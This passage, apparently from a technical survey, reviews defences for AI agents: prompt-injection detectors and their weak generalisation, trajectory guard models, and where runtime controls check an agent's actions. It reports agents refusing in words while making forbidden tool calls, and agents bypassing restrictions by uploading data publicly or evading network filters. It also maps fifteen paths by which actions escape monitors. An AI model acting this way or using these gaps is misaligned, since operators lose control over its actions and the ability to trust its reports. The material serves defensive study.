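A fair objection to Biswas's test is that its three detectors date from 2024 and 2025 and were not designed mainly for agents. Newer detectors are trained on tool results, and developers can retrain them when a new attack family appears.

Liu tests the first point most directly, using fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026. The injections came from AgentDojo, BIPIA and τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which Liu added attacks. For each benchmark, Liu set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of that benchmark's own harmless inputs, which is more favourable than an operator could expect. The table gives the share of injections caught by six of the detectors.

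| Detector | Year | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The objection is partly right. The Horizon-Labs detector, trained on agent-style inputs, did best on both agent benchmarks. At its default threshold it flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless results and only 0.7% of τ-bench's. Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks, so its scores did not come from memorising the answers. This is progress for an agent that pays suppliers, because every injection in AgentDojo is meant to make the agent take an action. Many of BIPIA's injections only change what the agent writes,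 and some are mild requests like those Biswas removed.

However, a detector's result on one benchmark is a poor guide to its result on another. PIGuard caught 95% of BIPIA's injections but only 2% of AgentDojo's. Liu measured how closely the detectors' rankings on those two benchmarks agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), and got 0.01. Even for the two agent benchmarks, the figure was only 0.28.

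The form of the training examples seems to matter more than the attack's exact words. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of the instructions that were in its training data and 56% of those that weren't. A vendor may therefore gain little by adding recent attacks to the training data as isolated sentences.

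*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets to measure how much ordinary testing overstates performance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

An AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than chance, so the probes had learned something general. But they had probably also learned shortcuts. If a dataset contains only attacks, a detector can score well by recognising that dataset's style, and a separate classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved results by less than one point.

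In some cases the probe missed every attack, which the average does not show. When one dataset of attacks on agents was left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% of those attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. A company that switches to a cheaper model could lose nearly all of a probe's protection against one kind of attack, even if it retrains the probe on the same data.

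Tests that withhold an attack family address the question more directly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an application's confidential instructions. When the researchers withheld each of four attack families in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks, with no false alarms. All four families had the same aim, which may have made the task easier, but the result suggests that a detector with a narrow job can catch attacks that use new methods. A finance department might do better with a detector for requests to change bank details than with one for prompt injection in general, though none of these studies tested that.

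A broader test gave a worse result. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) withheld three kinds of attack from training: disguised text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. The detector was 100% accurate on a random sample of familiar prompts and 75.5% accurate on the test with unfamiliar ones. Labelling every input in that test an attack would have been 66% accurate. Larger models and more examples of the familiar attacks did not consistently improve the result.

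Retraining the detector with 24 added examples of disguised and split attacks raised its accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test of those two kinds. But the retraining also taught the detector to treat harmless disguised text as an attack. In a further test with new formats, the share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Suppliers rarely send encoded text, so the finance department might accept this. A coding agent reads encoded data all the time, so its detector would also need harmless encoded examples in its training set.

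In Akhi's test with unfamiliar prompts, ProtectAI's existing detector was 93.6% accurate without any training on Akhi's data, probably because its developers had trained it on a wider range of attacks. However, it found only 36.7% of the attacks in a public set of human-written injections. A detector from the company deepset found 98.3%, but deepset had trained it on other examples from the same set.

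Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses can make it worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with a jailbreak family that a detector had been missing on Llama-3. The catch rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, Mistral, the same change reduced the catch rate for the target family from 44% to 32% and for the others from 47% to about 10%. Developers therefore need to retest every family after each update.

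Retraining also can't start until somebody notices the new attack. If a detector scores the attack near zero, it raises no alarm, and the operator may learn about the attack only from a missing payment.

A judge needs no retraining, since an operator can describe a new attack in its instructions. But its results can depend heavily on how those instructions are worded. Fomin gave the same model four versions, and it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The version that caught 93% also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which would make it useless for an accounts-payable mailbox. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested sixteen models on web pages, most of them built from injections found on real websites. Even the best model working from instructions alone flagged 14–15% of harmless pages. Some models identified an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it while doing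 a task.

No detector design performs best on every dataset. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) fixed detection thresholds using familiar data, then tested on three unfamiliar datasets. On the set that mixed injections with harmless prompts containing trigger words, a simple detector based on word frequencies had the best overall score, ahead of much larger neural networks. ProtectAI's detector caught none of the attacks in that set at a 1% false-positive rate.

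Most of the detectors in these studies are small models that anyone can download. The private detectors that Anthropic runs on its agents may generalise better, and their results against professionally written browser attacks were much stronger. Outsiders can't retrain them with one attack family left out to check this. A customer can roughly test any detector by using harmless tool results from its own agent to set the threshold, then measuring each attack family separately at that threshold, because an average could hide a family that gets through every time.

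Even this test would leave out attackers who adapt to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including detectors, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

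## Do detectors recognise harm that contains no attack text?

Every attack in those tests contained an instruction from the attacker, which a better detector might have found. An agent can also do harm when every message it reads or writes looks innocent. The accounts-payable agent could do this in four ways.

| Case | Example | What a detector would have to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A call the user did not authorise | The clerk asks the agent to check an invoice against the ledger, and the agent pays it | The payment with the clerk's request |
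| Permitted calls that add up to harm | The agent looks up suppliers' bank details, writes them to a spreadsheet and saves it in a folder that outsiders can open | The last call with the earlier ones |
| The agent's own mistake | The bank's system times out, and the agent pays again without checking whether the first payment went through | The second payment with the record of the first |
| A required step left undone | The agent copies bank details to a temporary file and finishes without deleting it | The finished task with what it should have included |

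The unauthorised payment goes to the right supplier for the right amount, and is wrong only because the clerk asked for a check. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why guard models built to moderate chat have little evidence to work with. An access policy could refuse the payment if someone had written a rule for this situation. A detector has to infer that the payment is unauthorised from the trajectory, which is the task's full record of instructions, tool calls and results.

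### Identical messages, different tools

Testing this is hard because safe and unsafe trajectories usually differ in many ways, and a detector might be responding to any of them. To isolate one difference, Jiao and Anderson built 180 pairs from TraceSafe, an April 2026 benchmark that makes unsafe trajectories by editing safe ones. Within each pair, every message and the final tool call match character for character, and only the description of the called tool differs.

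In one pair, the agent logs in to a user's social media account through a function that takes a username and a password. The safe version gives both parameters clear names and explains them. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explanation, so the agent can't be sure which one is the password.

For comparison, the researchers used 258 pairs of simulated conversations in which the harm was in the text. For example, the agent refuses a request for dangerous instructions in one conversation and answers it in the other.

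They scored all these trajectories with three guard models: Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and AgentDoG, which was trained on agent trajectories. A guard gets a pair right if it scores the unsafe member higher, so guessing gets half right. All three guards got more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs right, but none did better than guessing on the tool pairs.

The guards' internal states did contain the distinction. At each layer, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the unsafe and safe members of most of the pairs, then used that average to rank the two members of each remaining pair. Accuracy reached 94% in the guards and 98% in general-purpose models. It fell to 54% when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, so the signal depended on the tool in use. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the last one, which produces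 the guard's verdict.

The activation pattern for harmful content was almost unrelated to the pattern for unsafe tool use. Training a guard on more harmful text may therefore do little to improve how well it classifies tool calls.

These pairs are a narrow test, though. The agent passes the same values in both versions, and nobody reran the calls to check whether the vaguer description caused a failure. A guard could therefore reasonably label both versions safe. The pairs also don't test whether the user authorised the call, so they are only indirect evidence that a guard would miss the unauthorised payment.

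### From internal states to a detector

Jiao and Anderson turned this finding into a detector called TACIT. It runs a small open model over the whole trajectory and feeds that model's activations to a linear probe. The probe has only 5,121 trained parameters on the smaller of the two models they used. Because TACIT doesn't need the agent's own activations, a company could use it with an agent whose internals the company can't access.

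The researchers measured TACIT on six benchmarks with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe trajectories. This metric penalises a detector that always gives the same answer. If half the trajectories are unsafe and a detector calls every trajectory safe, its F1 is 67 out of 100 for the safe ones and 0 for the unsafe ones, so its macro-F1 is 33.

The table gives the mean macro-F1 across the six benchmarks. For the last column, the researchers left each benchmark out of TACIT's training before testing TACIT on it. They tested AgentDoG, the best of the three existing guards, as its developers released it.

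| Detector | Benchmarks included in TACIT's training | Benchmark left out of TACIT's training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The gain falls from 24 points to less than five on unfamiliar benchmarks. With a different underlying model, the one-layer version scored 58.3 on them, worse than AgentDoG.

Most of the large gain seems to come from the training data. When the researchers retrained the whole model on the same trajectories in the usual way, it scored 84.2, only two points below TACIT's best version. TACIT still takes less compute to train and runs faster, at about 40 milliseconds per verdict compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard.

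On TraceSafe, the source of the tool pairs, TACIT's best version scored 86.5 after training on other TraceSafe examples and 48.3 without them. Llama Guard 3 scored 48.2, and random guessing would score about 50. The model's internal states may well contain the information needed to recognise an unsafe call, but the probe needed training on similar calls to detect it. Detectors have the same trouble with unfamiliar injections.

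### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An unauthorised call can even come with a reassuring message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and asked them to take actions that each field's rules forbade. The researchers scored the tool calls and the final message separately.

Even when instructed to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, the models refused in words but made a forbidden call 219 times, in about 5% of runs. The problem was worse when the instructions encouraged tool use. Under those instructions, GPT-5.2 refused 266 requests but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of the requests it refused.

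The researchers scored only the last message, after all the tool calls. In some cases the model may have fetched the records, found that they were private and then declined to share them. That is better than leaking them, but if an agent pays a supplier and then explains why it shouldn't, it has still sent the money. A detector that screens only the agent's messages to the clerk would treat this refusal as good behaviour.

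Five of the seven forbidden requests in each field used jailbreak techniques, so a detector on the user's input might have caught some of them. The test is better evidence about where to put a check than about whether detectors recognise harm that contains no attack text.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking the forbidden calls and removing private data from tool results. This reduced leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. A company therefore can't relax the check on the assumption that an agent has learned from a refusal.

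### Mistakes with no attacker

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) tests detectors on trajectories where the user means well, the tools work as described and nobody is attacking. Its main test set contains 400 unsafe trajectories and 136 safe ones. For most of the unsafe ones, a model wrote a safe trajectory and then inserted one to three serious errors. The researchers kept only the results that all three human reviewers accepted.

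The errors fall into five groups:

- The agent does something the user didn't authorise, such as booking a hotel when asked to compare prices.
- It relies on a tool or permission that it doesn't have.
- It states facts without evidence, or contradicts what a tool returned.
- It skips a required check, such as confirming the account and amount before a transfer.
- It loses track of what has happened, and may repeat an action or report a failed one as successful.

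The last group includes the accounts-payable agent's double payment. The table shows how several detectors performed on the full trajectories. The guard models' rates are calculated from the published scores where necessary.

| Detector | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories passed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.25% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.25% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.5% | 91% |
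| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 26% |
| AgentDoG (Llama version) | 91.5% | 14% |
| AgentDoG (Qwen version) | 96% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 85.5% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 87.5% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 as a judge | 83% | 85% |
| Trained people | 94.5% | 89% |

The first three guards, built to moderate content, missed almost all the unsafe trajectories. The two AgentDoG models caught nearly all of them, but mainly because they flagged nearly every trajectory as unsafe. The better of the two was right 73.3% of the time. Flagging every trajectory would have been right 74.6% of the time. If the accounts-payable agent did 100 legitimate tasks a week, a guard that passed 7% of them would block 93.

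The general models did much better, but their instructions described the five groups of errors, while each guard used its developers' prompt. Some of the guards might improve with similar instructions. Higher reasoning effort didn't reliably help the judges. GPT-5.5's macro-F1 was 73 with low effort and 69 with high.

These figures also come from finished tasks, whereas a guardrail has to decide before the damage is done. The researchers therefore cut off 400 unsafe trajectories just after the first error and mixed them with 400 partial safe ones. GPT-5.5 caught 45% of these unsafe trajectories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 40%, about half as many as before. Stronger models have come out since, but any guardrail that acts in time will have less evidence than someone who reviews the whole task afterwards. A fixed check of the bank's records would probably prevent the double payment more reliably than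 any of these judges.

### Steps left undone

A guardrail that checks tool calls has nothing to check when the agent leaves out a call. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety step that the agent should have taken but didn't. In one of their examples, an agent adds a "remember me" option to a website's login page but doesn't add a check that rejects expired sessions. The option works, but an old login stays valid for longer than it should.

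The researchers ran two models on a set of programming tasks and examined the solutions that worked. They found unfulfilled obligations in 56.92% of GLM-5.3's runs and forbidden actions in 30.00%; some runs had both. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%.

The comparison depends on how faults are described, because insecure code could count either as a mistake in what the agent wrote or as a protection it left out. A language model assigned the labels, and different instructions might have led it to split the cases differently. A guard that looks only for forbidden actions would still miss many of these failures.

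Feng and colleagues then built a benchmark of 240 real coding trajectories, half of which left one to five obligations unfulfilled. They asked each detector to list what was missing.

| Detector | Missing steps found | Complete and correct lists | False alarms when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.8% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.6% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
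| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

The existing guards were at a disadvantage because their developers trained them to label content, not to list missing steps. Feng and colleagues trained ObligationGuard for this task on 40,000 artificial examples. It did best at finding missing steps, with about half as many false alarms as the strongest general models. However, it gave a complete and correct list in only about one case in five.

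Missing steps are harder to find in long tasks. Five general models found 43% of them on average when the earliest obligation arose within the last four actions, but 25% when more than 16 actions followed it. The share also fell as the number of missing steps rose, from 58% when there was one to 24% when there were five. An agent that copies bank details to a temporary file at the start of a long Friday run is therefore a difficult case.

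The natural time to look for missing steps is when the agent tries to finish. In a further test, a coding agent attempted 186 tasks, and a guard reviewed its work at that point, once per task. Without the review, 6.5% of the solutions worked and passed the security tests. A simple reminder to recheck for safety problems raised this to 8.1%, advice from Claude Opus 4.8 to 12.4% and advice from ObligationGuard to 15.1%. The share of solutions that worked, whether secure or not, hardly changed.

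This is a useful gain, although 22 working solutions still failed the security tests after ObligationGuard's advice. All the evidence comes from coding, so a guard for payments would need its own examples. A finance department that knows which steps matter could also have the harness check them directly, for instance by keeping the task open until the temporary file is deleted.

### Verdicts that depend on a label

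Detectors can also stop a harmless action because of how the harness presents it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied this in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, using 1,220 steps derived from the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo's attacks wrap the injected text in tags labelled "INFORMATION". Those tags appeared in the history of every unsafe step and of 321 safe ones, where the agent's next action was harmless.

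Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, blocked 74% of safe steps whose history contained the tags and 0.4% of safe steps whose history did not. Steps with and without the tags also differ in other ways, so the researchers selected 64 steps with tags, half of them safe, and changed only the labels. The judge assessed each version three times.

Changing the "INFORMATION" tag to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" lowered the judge's overall blocking rate by 8.33 percentage points, and replacing the tools' names with meaningless codes raised it by 11.46 points. The judge blocked every unsafe step in every version, so these changes came entirely from safe steps. The agent's actions had the same effects each time, but the judge's accuracy was 73% with the original labels, 82% with the new tags and 62% with the coded tool names.

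The new tag makes it clearer to the judge that the text came from outside, so the change is not purely cosmetic. An unfamiliar tool name could also be a fair reason for caution. But a company that renames its payment tool during a software update probably doesn't expect its guard to start blocking genuine payments.

Changing the tags affected other guards less. GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking rate changed by about one point or less, and TS-Guard, a guard model trained to check agents' tool calls, changed its verdict on three of the 64 steps. A company could run the same test on its own guard by replaying harmless calls with different tags.

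Benchmarks can reward shortcuts of this kind. In the AgentDojo steps, 40 of the 51 tools appeared only in safe steps or only in unsafe ones. A simple program that learned only the usual label for each tool's name had an F1 of 0.90 on familiar kinds of task, but 0.50 on a new kind. A guard could therefore score well on these steps without being able to tell whether the user wanted the action.

### Training guards on whole tasks

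Developers have responded by training guards on complete trajectories, which matters most when permitted calls add up to harm. Cartagena and Teixeira mention earlier research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, describe a way to produce the training data and keep it current:

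1. A research agent searches public papers and security reports for new threats. It collected 110 papers and sorted them into 32 attack methods and 28 kinds of harm.
2. A model turns these into tasks for an agent. Each task has a few steps that look reasonable by themselves but lead to harm together.
3. An agent carries out the tasks with real tools. Some runs end in harm, while in others the agent refuses or fails.
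4. An automatic labeller marks each complete run as safe or unsafe, and the researchers train a guard model on the results.
5. They test the guard on runs they have held back, then use its errors to decide which new tasks to create.

The researchers tested BraveGuard on AgentHazard, a separate benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents that use computers. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, seven existing guards averaged 38.79% accuracy and caught 20% of the unsafe runs, while three guards trained with BraveGuard averaged 82.38% accuracy and caught 91%.

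That average includes several guards built for chat, which makes the improvement look larger. The better AgentDoG model was right 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 as a judge was right 74%. About 74% of the runs were unsafe, so a detector that flagged every run would have matched GPT-5.4's accuracy.

The published rates also imply that the three BraveGuard models flagged between 26 and 32 of the 68 safe runs, a false-positive rate of 38–47%. The safe runs came from a benchmark designed to produce harm, so they probably look more suspicious than a normal week's payments.

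BraveGuard generalised fairly well to ATBench, a benchmark with a different record format. One of its models was 86.4% accurate, compared with 55.3% for an ordinary Qwen3Guard model. The two AgentDoG models scored slightly higher, at just over 87%, but Jiao and Anderson point out that ATBench came from the same process as AgentDoG's training data. On HINTBench, the two AgentDoG models rejected most of the safe trajectories, so, as with injection detectors, a high score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the score on another.

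BraveGuard can learn only from threats that appear in public sources and that its developers can turn into tasks. It was trained on runs from a single agent, OpenClaw, so it may do worse on other agents' records. On AgentHazard, it did worse on data theft and on getting around compliance rules than on most other kinds of harm, perhaps because these two harms often depend on subtle links between steps. The spreadsheet of bank details would be one example.

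### Tracking risk from step to step

A guard that reads the whole trajectory before every call gets slower as the task gets longer. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary, a list of numbers that a small neural network updates at each step. In the paper's example of gradual harm, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file, and it is harmful only because of the earlier steps.

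Before each action, DreamGuard predicts how the action would change the summary. It uses the prediction to produce two scores. The first estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the second estimates whether the task is heading towards harm. To train the second score, the researchers gave the harmful step a target of 1 and the steps shortly before it targets that decrease with distance from the harm.

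The second score can be noisy, so DreamGuard averages it in two ways. One average covers all the steps so far but gives recent ones more weight, and the other covers only a short recent window. If *h* is the immediate score and *a* and *w* are the two averages, the combined risk is roughly

S = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

The actual system also gives each term a weight. Suppose *h* is 0.05 and one slightly worrying step has raised both averages to 0.06. The combined risk, S, is about 0.16. If similar steps continue until both averages reach 0.30, S rises to about 0.53, even though no step looks worse than the first. DreamGuard blocks an action when *h* is too high and pauses the agent when S is too high. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe trajectories.

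In their tests, DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call on average and stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the unsafe trajectories where risk built up gradually. A guard that stopped every task at the first step would score 100% on that second measure, so the test on running agents gives a better idea of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. In that test, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of the agents' usefulness, which was the best balance among the guards tested.

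DreamGuard also depends on labelled examples that identify where the harm began. A company that has never had a leak through a shared folder would have to borrow or invent such examples. The same sequence of calls can also be harmless, for instance if the clerk asked the agent to share the spreadsheet with the company's auditor. To tell the two cases apart, the guard would need data on who can open the folder, which the trajectory may not include.

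## Does every action pass a checkpoint?

A guard that reads an agent's trajectory can miss actions because the trajectory is often incomplete. If the accounts-payable agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted.

Rules on tool calls have the same gap. Suppose the script logs in to the bank with saved credentials and sends €4,900 to a stranger. The payment rule would refuse this because the account isn't in the ledger, but the rule runs only at the payment tool, which the script never calls. This is why Anderson required a reference monitor to check every attempt.

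Agents sometimes bypass a restriction even when no attacker is involved. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In the first, an agent already had the data it needed, but uploaded it to a public website to get a link that its browser tool could cite. In the second, several agents building a spreadsheet had been told to use only local files. When a fault kept them from opening one another's work, they exchanged the spreadsheet on a file-sharing site outside the company's control.

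### Fifteen paths and where a control can check them

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and compares them with eight placements of a control, from no control to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a control there can monitor actions that no tool call describes.

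Each action has one of three outcomes:

- It is "checked" if its route crosses a point where the control can evaluate it.
- It is "bypassed" if its route crosses no such point and nothing else blocks it.
- It is "prevented" if something outside the control's policy blocks it, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections.

"Checked" does not mean "judged correctly". A control that approves every payment it receives has checked them all.

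The table groups the 15 paths into families and shows how many in each family each of three placements would always check. Toyoda and colleagues derived these figures from the designs. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how a company connects its systems. The gateway in the table is a simple one that handles only calls to remote tool servers.

| Family (number of paths) | Example | Gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
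|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness (2) | A tool's own code opens a file | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate programs (2) | The agent runs a script | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct network use (2) | The script contacts a website | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Remote tool server (1) | The agent asks the bank's server for a payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local tool server (2) | The agent queries a ledger on the same machine | 0 | 2 | 2 |
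| Tool that calls another tool (1) | A reporting tool queries the ledger | Depends | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation (1) | The agent hands the invoices to a second agent | Depends | Depends | 1 |
| Deferred work (1) | The agent schedules a job for tonight | 0 | 0 | Depends |
| Outside ordinary tool calls (3) | A tool server sends a request back to the harness | 0, and 1 depends | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 1 | 5 | 13 |

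Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- A tool's code, running inside the harness, can act on files or the network directly.
- A helper program on the same machine can act for the agent or pass its requests on.
- A scheduler can run a job later, as a separate program.
- A program can keep working after the tool call that started it has returned.
- A tool server can send its own request to the harness.

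Adding more gateways or harness checks doesn't help with these five routes, because none of them passes through such a check. Even a kernel-level control catches the scheduled job only if it monitors something the job eventually does.

One of the five is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file edits as an example of the first path, but Claude Code applies permission rules to edits before it makes them. What goes unchecked is what a tool's code does after the harness has approved the call. The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it from real harnesses and discussions with two AI models, and there is no proof that it covers every path.

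Most of the products they classified have narrow coverage, and gateways are the largest group. A gateway covers only the calls routed through it, but a company that buys one may well assume it covers everything the agent does.

### What the test runs found

A control's own log can't reveal the actions that never reached it. guardscope therefore compares that log with an independent record from the kernel:

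1. The software sets up a harness with a control in one of the eight placements. It then sends an action that the control must refuse and waits until the refusal works. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would appear to miss actions.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions. Seven are tool calls. The other eight write files, start programs, read credentials or use the network directly.
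3. A separate sensor records what happens in the kernel.
4. The software compares the two records. If an action took effect and the control logged no decision, the action bypassed the control. If the control logged a refusal, the kernel record must contain no trace of the action.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Took effect unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool calls | Remote tool calls | 0 | All the others |
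| The same gateway, outgoing traffic blocked | Remote tool calls | 2 | All the others |
| Gateway for all tool calls, outgoing traffic blocked | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Harness permissions | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Kernel-level control | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Most of these runs used Microsoft's gateway and an open-source harness called Pi. Adding the gateway to Pi's own permissions did not increase the number of actions checked. The gateway gave the remote tool calls a second check, but the eight actions that weren't tool calls still took effect unchecked.

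ActPlane, the only product in the researchers' classification that enforces policies in the kernel, had the same totals for almost the opposite reason. It checked seven of the eight actions that the other controls missed, and killed one program as it started. But it missed all seven tool calls because it did not monitor the channels that carried them, and it missed one network message because of a documented gap. The derived figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit for a kernel-level control, and a real product may check far fewer. ActPlane also failed to load on the other Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

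Harness permissions and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, if their separate results can be added. Blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped the remaining one, but nobody tested that combination.

The figure of eight in 15 doesn't measure how often a working agent avoids its checks, because the researchers chose the actions. These actions also covered only four of the 15 paths: direct operations inside the harness, direct network use, and calls to remote and local tool servers. On those four, the results matched the derived table for every placement above the kernel, but ActPlane fell short of it. The findings for the other 11 paths, including four of the five that escape everything below the kernel, come from analysis alone. The runs also contained no attacks, so they don't measure how well any of these products protects an agent.

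### What blocking outgoing traffic adds

A network filter can block every outgoing connection except those to the gateway. In the guardscope runs, this stopped both direct network actions, and the kernel record confirmed that they had no effect. The filter works without analysis of what a script is meant to do, so it suits tools that can do anything.

For the accounts-payable agent, the filter would stop the script from reaching the bank if the payment tool runs on another machine and only that machine can contact the bank. The finance department could also keep the bank credentials on that machine, so the script could not log in. This seems a better use of effort than trying to recognise every script that might send a payment.

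The filter doesn't stop a script from deleting the ledger or changing a file on its own machine. And it has to cover every kind of network traffic. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a report from OpenAI that a research agent in a training environment reached an outside chatbot by a route its network filter did not cover. Data can also leave through any approved address, as when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files through Anthropic's own service.

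### Coverage and meaning

A kernel-level control covers more paths than a gateway but provides less information about each action. A gateway that handles a payment request receives the tool's name, the amount and the account number. A kernel-level control may record only that a program connected to an address, so a genuine payment and a fraudulent one could produce identical records. Its records also include activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

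*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on the files where an agent keeps its memory, instructions and settings. For example, the accounts-payable agent might keep a note of each supplier's bank details, and an email containing injected instructions could cause it to change one. The agent is allowed to edit its notes, so the operating system treats this as an ordinary edit.

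The operating system identified the changed file and the responsible program in all 21 attacks, but it did the same in 21 matching harmless runs, so this information could not distinguish attacks from harmless runs. Three strict file controls blocked all six ways of changing the memory file that the researchers tried, but they also blocked an update the operator had approved. Weaker controls let the agent replace or delete the file.

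Detectors based on this evidence had to trade coverage for fewer false alarms. One caught all 55 attacks but flagged 58 of 60 normal runs. Two others flagged only three normal runs but could assess just 23 of the attacks, and the better one caught 15.

Kernel rules can also block legitimate actions. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a coding agent that should build a program without reading one of the program's source files. If a kernel rule denies the agent access to that file, the compiler the agent starts inherits the restriction and the build fails.

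Controls above the kernel have the opposite problem, since they may have information about an action's purpose but not about all its effects. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with what happened after each approval. In one case, an agent requested approval for a standard installation command, which then ran a second script and wrote a file that the record didn't mention. In 40 of the 111 cases, the record left out at least one kind of effect, such as a file change or a network connection. Accounting for what each type of command usually does reduced this to 17, and reading the project's configuration as well reduced it to 13.

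If two approval requests are identical but only one leads to a download, no rule that reads only the request can allow one and refuse the other. The rule needs more information. Zhang and colleagues provided it by predicting each command's effects and adding the predictions to the request. In 17 test workflows, this cut the number of undisclosed effects from ten to three. But the policy they tested asked for another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and people who receive that many prompts tend to stop reading them.

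*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn written instructions into rules that the kernel can enforce. For example, "run the tests before committing" becomes a rule that kills the commit command unless a named test program has finished successfully since the last edit. The kernel tracks the order of events, so the rule still works if the agent commits from inside a script.

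The researchers tested this with 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, they prepared two runs that obeyed it and three that broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through a file that looked harmless. Three controls on tool calls detected 34–40% of the violations overall and almost none of those made through a file. ActPlane detected 77%. It also wrongly flagged 18 of the 76 compliant runs, fewer than any of the other three, nearly always because the model had written a rule that was too broad.

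Agents corrected 98% of the violations that ActPlane detected when each block came with an explanation, but only 31% when the same kernel rules gave a generic error.

In a further test of 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 that had ended unsafely without it. Some of the tasks it missed made changes inside another service, such as in its database, which the kernel-level rules did not cover. This gap is serious for the accounts-payable agent, because a payment changes the bank's records, not a local file. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for runtime controls, recommends kernel-level enforcement as a backstop to gateways and other controls that receive the content of each action.

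### Does kernel-level evidence improve detection?

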